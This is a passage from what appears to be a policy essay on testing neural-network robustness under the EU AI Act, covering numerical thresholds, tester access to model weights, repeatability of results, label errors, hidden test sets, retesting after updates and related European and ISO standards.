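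An authority that doubts a product already on sale faces the opposite difficulty. If the provider has followed a harmonised standard, the authority has to prove that the product does not comply. Suppose the authority stages 100 encounters and the detector misses three people. The measured rate is 3%, above the 1% limit, but the lower 95% confidence bound is about 0.8%, so the authority can't show that the true rate exceeds the limit. The provider can't show that it is below the limit either. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, so a standard needs to specify this along with the number of samples.

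### Whether a standard should print numbers

The current draft standards set no numerical thresholds. This is consistent with the Act, whose requirements are deliberately open-ended, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to cover only procedure, partly because European standards bodies tend to avoid difficult value judgments.

The argument for printed numbers is that they make products easier to compare and requirements easier to enforce. If two companies sell yard detectors, and one tests against a limit of 1% while the other tests against 5%, knowing that both passed doesn't tell a buyer much. The more careful company also bears higher costs. The Commission argues in its request that performance-based standards help create equal conditions of competition, which are hard to achieve if each competitor sets its own pass mark. Numbers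 matter most for products that no outside body inspects before sale. An authority could rerun the test and compare the result with a published limit, instead of arguing about whether the provider had good enough reasons for its own limit.

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the limit because the choice is a value judgement with consequences for civil liability. Anyone could then repeat the test against the same limit and confirm or refute the certificate. Tamponi and colleagues point out that European standards also undergo a formal check for whether their mandatory parts leave room for arbitrary choices, and a threshold based on "context" leaves a lot of room for them.

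By contrast, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because high-risk uses differ too much. For example, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. The JRC also doubts that uniform accuracy thresholds can work.

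Numerical thresholds can also become outdated. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks risk becoming obsolete within months, while even an accelerated European standard took about a year. And publishing a threshold encourages providers to aim for exactly that number. A company that knows the test perturbations and the pass mark can train its network on those perturbations until it passes, and neglect everything else.

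The objection about fit is convincing against a single threshold for all AI systems, but not against thresholds for particular products. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the test methods and let sector standards set the limits. A clinical standard could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity, over a stated range of disease rates, for software that sorts patients by urgency. A railway standard could use the same tests with different limits. Biometric testing already works this way, with a common method and separate limits for each scheme.

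How soon a threshold goes out of date depends on where it comes from. A limit based on the state of the art is outdated as soon as products improve. A limit of one injury in 100,000 hours doesn't change when networks improve, although people may come to expect greater safety. Attacks and test images also go out of date, but they can go in an annex with an expiry date. Tamponi and colleagues suggest that the standards bodies maintain a repository of recommended tests, to which providers can propose additions.

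The risk of gaming is a weak argument for leaving out numerical thresholds. A provider that chooses its own threshold doesn't need to train for the test, because it can pick one that its network already meets. Testing on data that providers haven't seen would reduce gaming whoever sets the threshold.

Printed thresholds therefore make most sense for products that many companies sell for the same purpose, such as chest X-ray readers or pedestrian detectors, where a committee can estimate the harm or measure how well people do the same task. For a product unlike any other, a committee would be guessing. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where thresholds are unknown, standards could require a gradual release with close monitoring. A standard could also require a provider to publish its calculation along with the result. A safety officer who thinks that 10% of the yard detector's misses would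 injure somebody could then change that one figure and see that the average limit should be 0.1%.

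## Carrying out the tests: access, repeatability and updates

A published threshold is useful only if competent laboratories testing the same product against it usually reach the same verdict. Two laboratories may still disagree, even if they follow the same written procedure. One may have the network's weights while the other can only send it inputs, a few wrong labels can decide a close case, and the provider may have updated the product between tests.

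### What the tester can reach

The terms black-box (queries only) and white-box (weights as well) also describe testers' access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

There is less agreement about "grey-box". In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) it means limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its answers, and permission to train it further. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it means the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that runs another firm's model. Two laboratories could therefore both report a grey-box test and have seen entirely different things. A standard would do better to list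 the items a tester needs:

| Test | What the tester needs | Can a provider who rents another firm's model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or newly collected data | Queries and correct labels | Yes |
| Rewording | Queries | Yes |
| Failure probability by counting | Queries, from 299 for a 1% limit to about 30,000 for 0.01% | Yes, at a cost |
| Failure probability from a bell curve | The score of every label | Only if the model's owner releases scores |
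| AutoAttack | Gradients, so in practice the weights | No, apart from the part that uses random search |
| Adaptive attack | Weights, design and code | No |
| Proof | Weights and the exact arithmetic | No |

Under the AI Act, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. It can require further tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It gets the trained model and its parameters only if it makes a reasoned request after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

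That order works for tests on altered data, but much less well for attacks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that queries can't efficiently cover all possible inputs, so results depend on the technique the evaluator uses. Two laboratories are therefore more likely to get different attack results if they don't have the weights.

A notified body could partly test robustness without the weights by having the provider run a named attack on its own machines and hand over any altered inputs that fool the network. If the attack finds nothing, the body can't tell whether the network is robust or the attack was badly run. A request for the weights seems easiest to justify in that case.

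A provider who builds on another firm's model often can't hand over the weights. Outside testers of the most advanced models depend on the developer's discretion and can often only query the models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but a small recruitment company presumably has little bargaining power over a large model developer. It could choose a model with public weights, which would make gradient attacks possible, but not proofs of robustness.

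The situation is simpler when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. For many such systems, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for any third-party assessment that the Act requires before sale. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies.

### Chance, machines and wrong labels

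Two laboratories with the same access can reach opposite verdicts if each draws its own random noise. If the limit on the failure probability is 1% and the network's true rate is 0.1%, each laboratory passes the network 74% of the time with the test that allows no failures in 299 samples, so the two disagree 38% of the time. Allowing two failures in 628 samples cuts that to about 5%. If the true rate is half the limit, they disagree 30% of the time even with the 1,941-sample test.

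The laboratories could avoid this by using the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" draws. The second test would then use identical noise, so it would check the first laboratory's work but add no new evidence about the network. A provider who knew the seed in advance could train the network on exactly that noise. The assessor should therefore choose the seed after the provider has handed over the final version, and include it in the report.

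Repeating a test with the same seed doesn't guarantee the same outputs. The rounding differences that can undermine a proof also affect tests, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Attack results are especially sensitive to these differences because attacks look for inputs close to a decision boundary. Laboratories should record the hardware and software versions, test the configuration that customers will receive, and compare the outputs for each input instead of the final scores.

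Wrong labels are probably a bigger problem. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had crowd workers check them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet. A system that classified every input correctly would fail a 1% error limit on such data.

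The errors can also change which network looks better. ResNet-50 beats the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet's original labels, but Northcutt and colleagues found that, with corrected labels, ResNet-18 does better if the images that were mislabelled become only slightly more common. Larger networks seem to learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Test sets for language models also contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in a popular exam-style benchmark contain an error.

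Rewording tests don't depend on correct labels because they only compare two outputs. For other tests, at least two people should label each input independently beforehand, and a third should settle disagreements. If labels are corrected after the test, a provider will dispute those that disagree with its network's outputs but not wrong ones that agree, so its score can only rise. Whoever reviews the disputed labels should therefore also review a random sample of the others, without knowing which ones were disputed.

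### Why a public test set wears out

A provider who has the test images can train on them, or choose among many versions of a network by their scores on them. Researchers reused the ImageNet test images for years, yet the ranking of networks hardly changed on newly collected images. But a company that needs a certificate has a stronger motive than a researcher to exploit the test images, and training data gathered from billions of web pages may include a public test by accident.

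In its evaluations of face recognition, the US standards institute NIST runs developers' software on images that the developers never receive. A notified body under Annex VII could also use its access to the training data to search for copies of the hidden images.

Hidden test sets also become less reliable with repeated use, though more slowly, because the provider learns something from each score. Suppose a provider submits 20 versions of a network, all with a true accuracy of 85%, to a hidden test of 1,000 images. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% by chance. A scheme should therefore limit the number of submissions, and could report only pass or fail.

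If replacing the images caused a drop like the one on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a network that passed one year could fail the next without having changed. Two laboratories with separate hidden sets could likewise reach different results for the same network. They could run a few reference networks on both sets and adjust the pass mark for the difference, much as examination boards do when one year's paper is harder. Replacing only a quarter of the images each year would also leave enough overlap to measure the change.

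### When an update needs a new test

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the modified system stays with its current user. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to robustness, because a provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance without testing again. In June 2026, the AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

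If a notified body certified the system, the provider has to tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

Retraining, even on the same data, is the change most likely to require repeating the whole test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and about 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. A provider who checked only accuracy on ordinary images after retraining would miss most of this variation.

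Compression, which shrinks a network so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can have a similar effect. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks with many of their weights removed kept nearly the same overall accuracy but did worse on damaged images. The deployment clause in ISO's draft of Part 3 covers such changes, but only recommends checking that the network still meets its thresholds.

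For compression and new hardware, a simpler test may be enough. The evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same perturbed inputs and counts how often their outputs differ, which requires no labels. If they agree on all of 2,995 independent inputs, then at 95% confidence the new version fails at most 0.1 percentage points more often than the old one. If the upper limit on the old version's failure rate was 0.8%, the new version's rate would stay below 1%, though both limits hold together only with about 90% confidence. This doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker would search the new version for its own weak points, so the evaluator has to run the attack again.

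Some updates can be approved in advance. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, according to the European Commission's page on Article 43. The FDA's guidance on planned changes to medical devices also requires the manufacturer to assess each change's benefits and risks and set acceptance criteria in the plan, so it can't lower the criteria when an update does badly. The EU's rule would be stronger with a similar condition.

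A provider who rents a model has less control, since the owner may change it without notice. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for robustness audits drawn from earlier research. The practitioners' comments added only one requirement, which concerned external components such as rented models. The provider can ask for a fixed version by contract, and can send the model the same few hundred inputs every day to see whether the pattern of answers shifts.

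### Monitoring after sale

The draft of Part 3 requires repeated tests during operation. It also describes a "bottom-up" approach, in which the evaluator collects failures from the field and looks for kinds of perturbation that nobody had listed. A carmaker could find a condition such as reflective clothing this way.

Small samples make monitoring slow. Suppose that doctors check 300 random cases a month from a system that fails on 1% of them, and that seven or more failures in a month trigger an alarm. If the failure rate stays at 1%, a false alarm will occur in about one year out of three. If the rate doubles to 2%, the chance of an alarm is only about 39% in any one month and 78% within three months. The provider can also watch figures that need no labels, such as the share of images the system rejects, which would have shown the trouble in the Thai clinics within days.

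The AI Act requires a plan for monitoring after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 15 starts to apply. But the plan gets little outside scrutiny. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the internal control procedure requires only a one-time check of the provider's quality management and monitoring. Notified bodies, by contrast, carry out periodic audits and may test the system again. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, consider a single inspection inconclusive for systems that keep learning or are opaque. Most neural networks fit that description, including CV screeners, which notified bodies don't assess.

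### Trial assessments

Existing schemes mostly assess how a company works. Since 2021, the French national testing laboratory LNE has certified the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain their AI. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, has six dimensions, one of which is reliability, including robustness. Developers using it argue that their measures meet their own objectives. MISSION KI, a German government-funded initiative, developed a voluntary quality standard for systems below the high-risk class. TÜV Austria, a testing company, comes closer to testing the product itself, since one of its experts co-wrote the proposal to test systems on independent random samples from a defined domain.

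Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a larger trial in 2025, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing companies. Two of its lessons are relevant to robustness: suitable test data rarely exist in advance, and testers often need to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. But because each product was matched with one tester, the pilot couldn't show whether a second would have reached the same verdict.

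The survey by Owotogbe and colleagues doesn't fill that gap. About 81% of the ratings were favourable and all 43 requirements had support, but it is easy to agree with a general requirement, and nobody has yet tried the set in a real robustness audit. Ordinary laboratories use ring trials to check whether their results agree. A coordinator sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. Ring trials suit neural networks better than blood samples because every laboratory can have an identical copy of the network.

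### The rules for assessors

The draft European standard prEN 18285 covers the assessment itself. According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, it sets out procedures for internal control and for assessments by a notified body. Work began in October 2024, and DIN still listed it as a project in mid-November 2026. It is intended for providers, so it could help a company that assesses itself, but its published summary mentions no particular robustness test.

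ISO/IEC 42007 offers a framework and guidance for organisations that set up certification schemes. According to DAkkS, the German accreditation body, it supplements an existing general standard on such schemes. Its draft dates from August 2026, and the German public enquiry closed on 3 November (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026)). The related ISO/IEC 42006 has been available since 2025, but it is for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, not its products.

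Two newer proposals address repeatability more directly. One would govern how to assess whether an AI system's outputs are correct, and national bodies could vote until 29 April on starting it, ETUC reported. The other, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, is a framework for describing an AI system as the object of an assessment. Such a description matters because two laboratories can't compare verdicts unless they know they tested the same weights, prompts and software.

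The European telecommunications standards body ETSI released a security standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. It sets minimum requirements against threats such as data poisoning and covers deep neural networks. Its companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The catalogue entry of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), does not link EN 304 223 to any EU law, so following the standard probably brings no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

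ETSI has published TS 104 008, a specification for systems that change after sale. The specification, announced on 29 January 2026, describes conformity assessment through continuous auditing, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*. A provider could use it to organise repeated robustness tests, but would need to get the tests and thresholds elsewhere.
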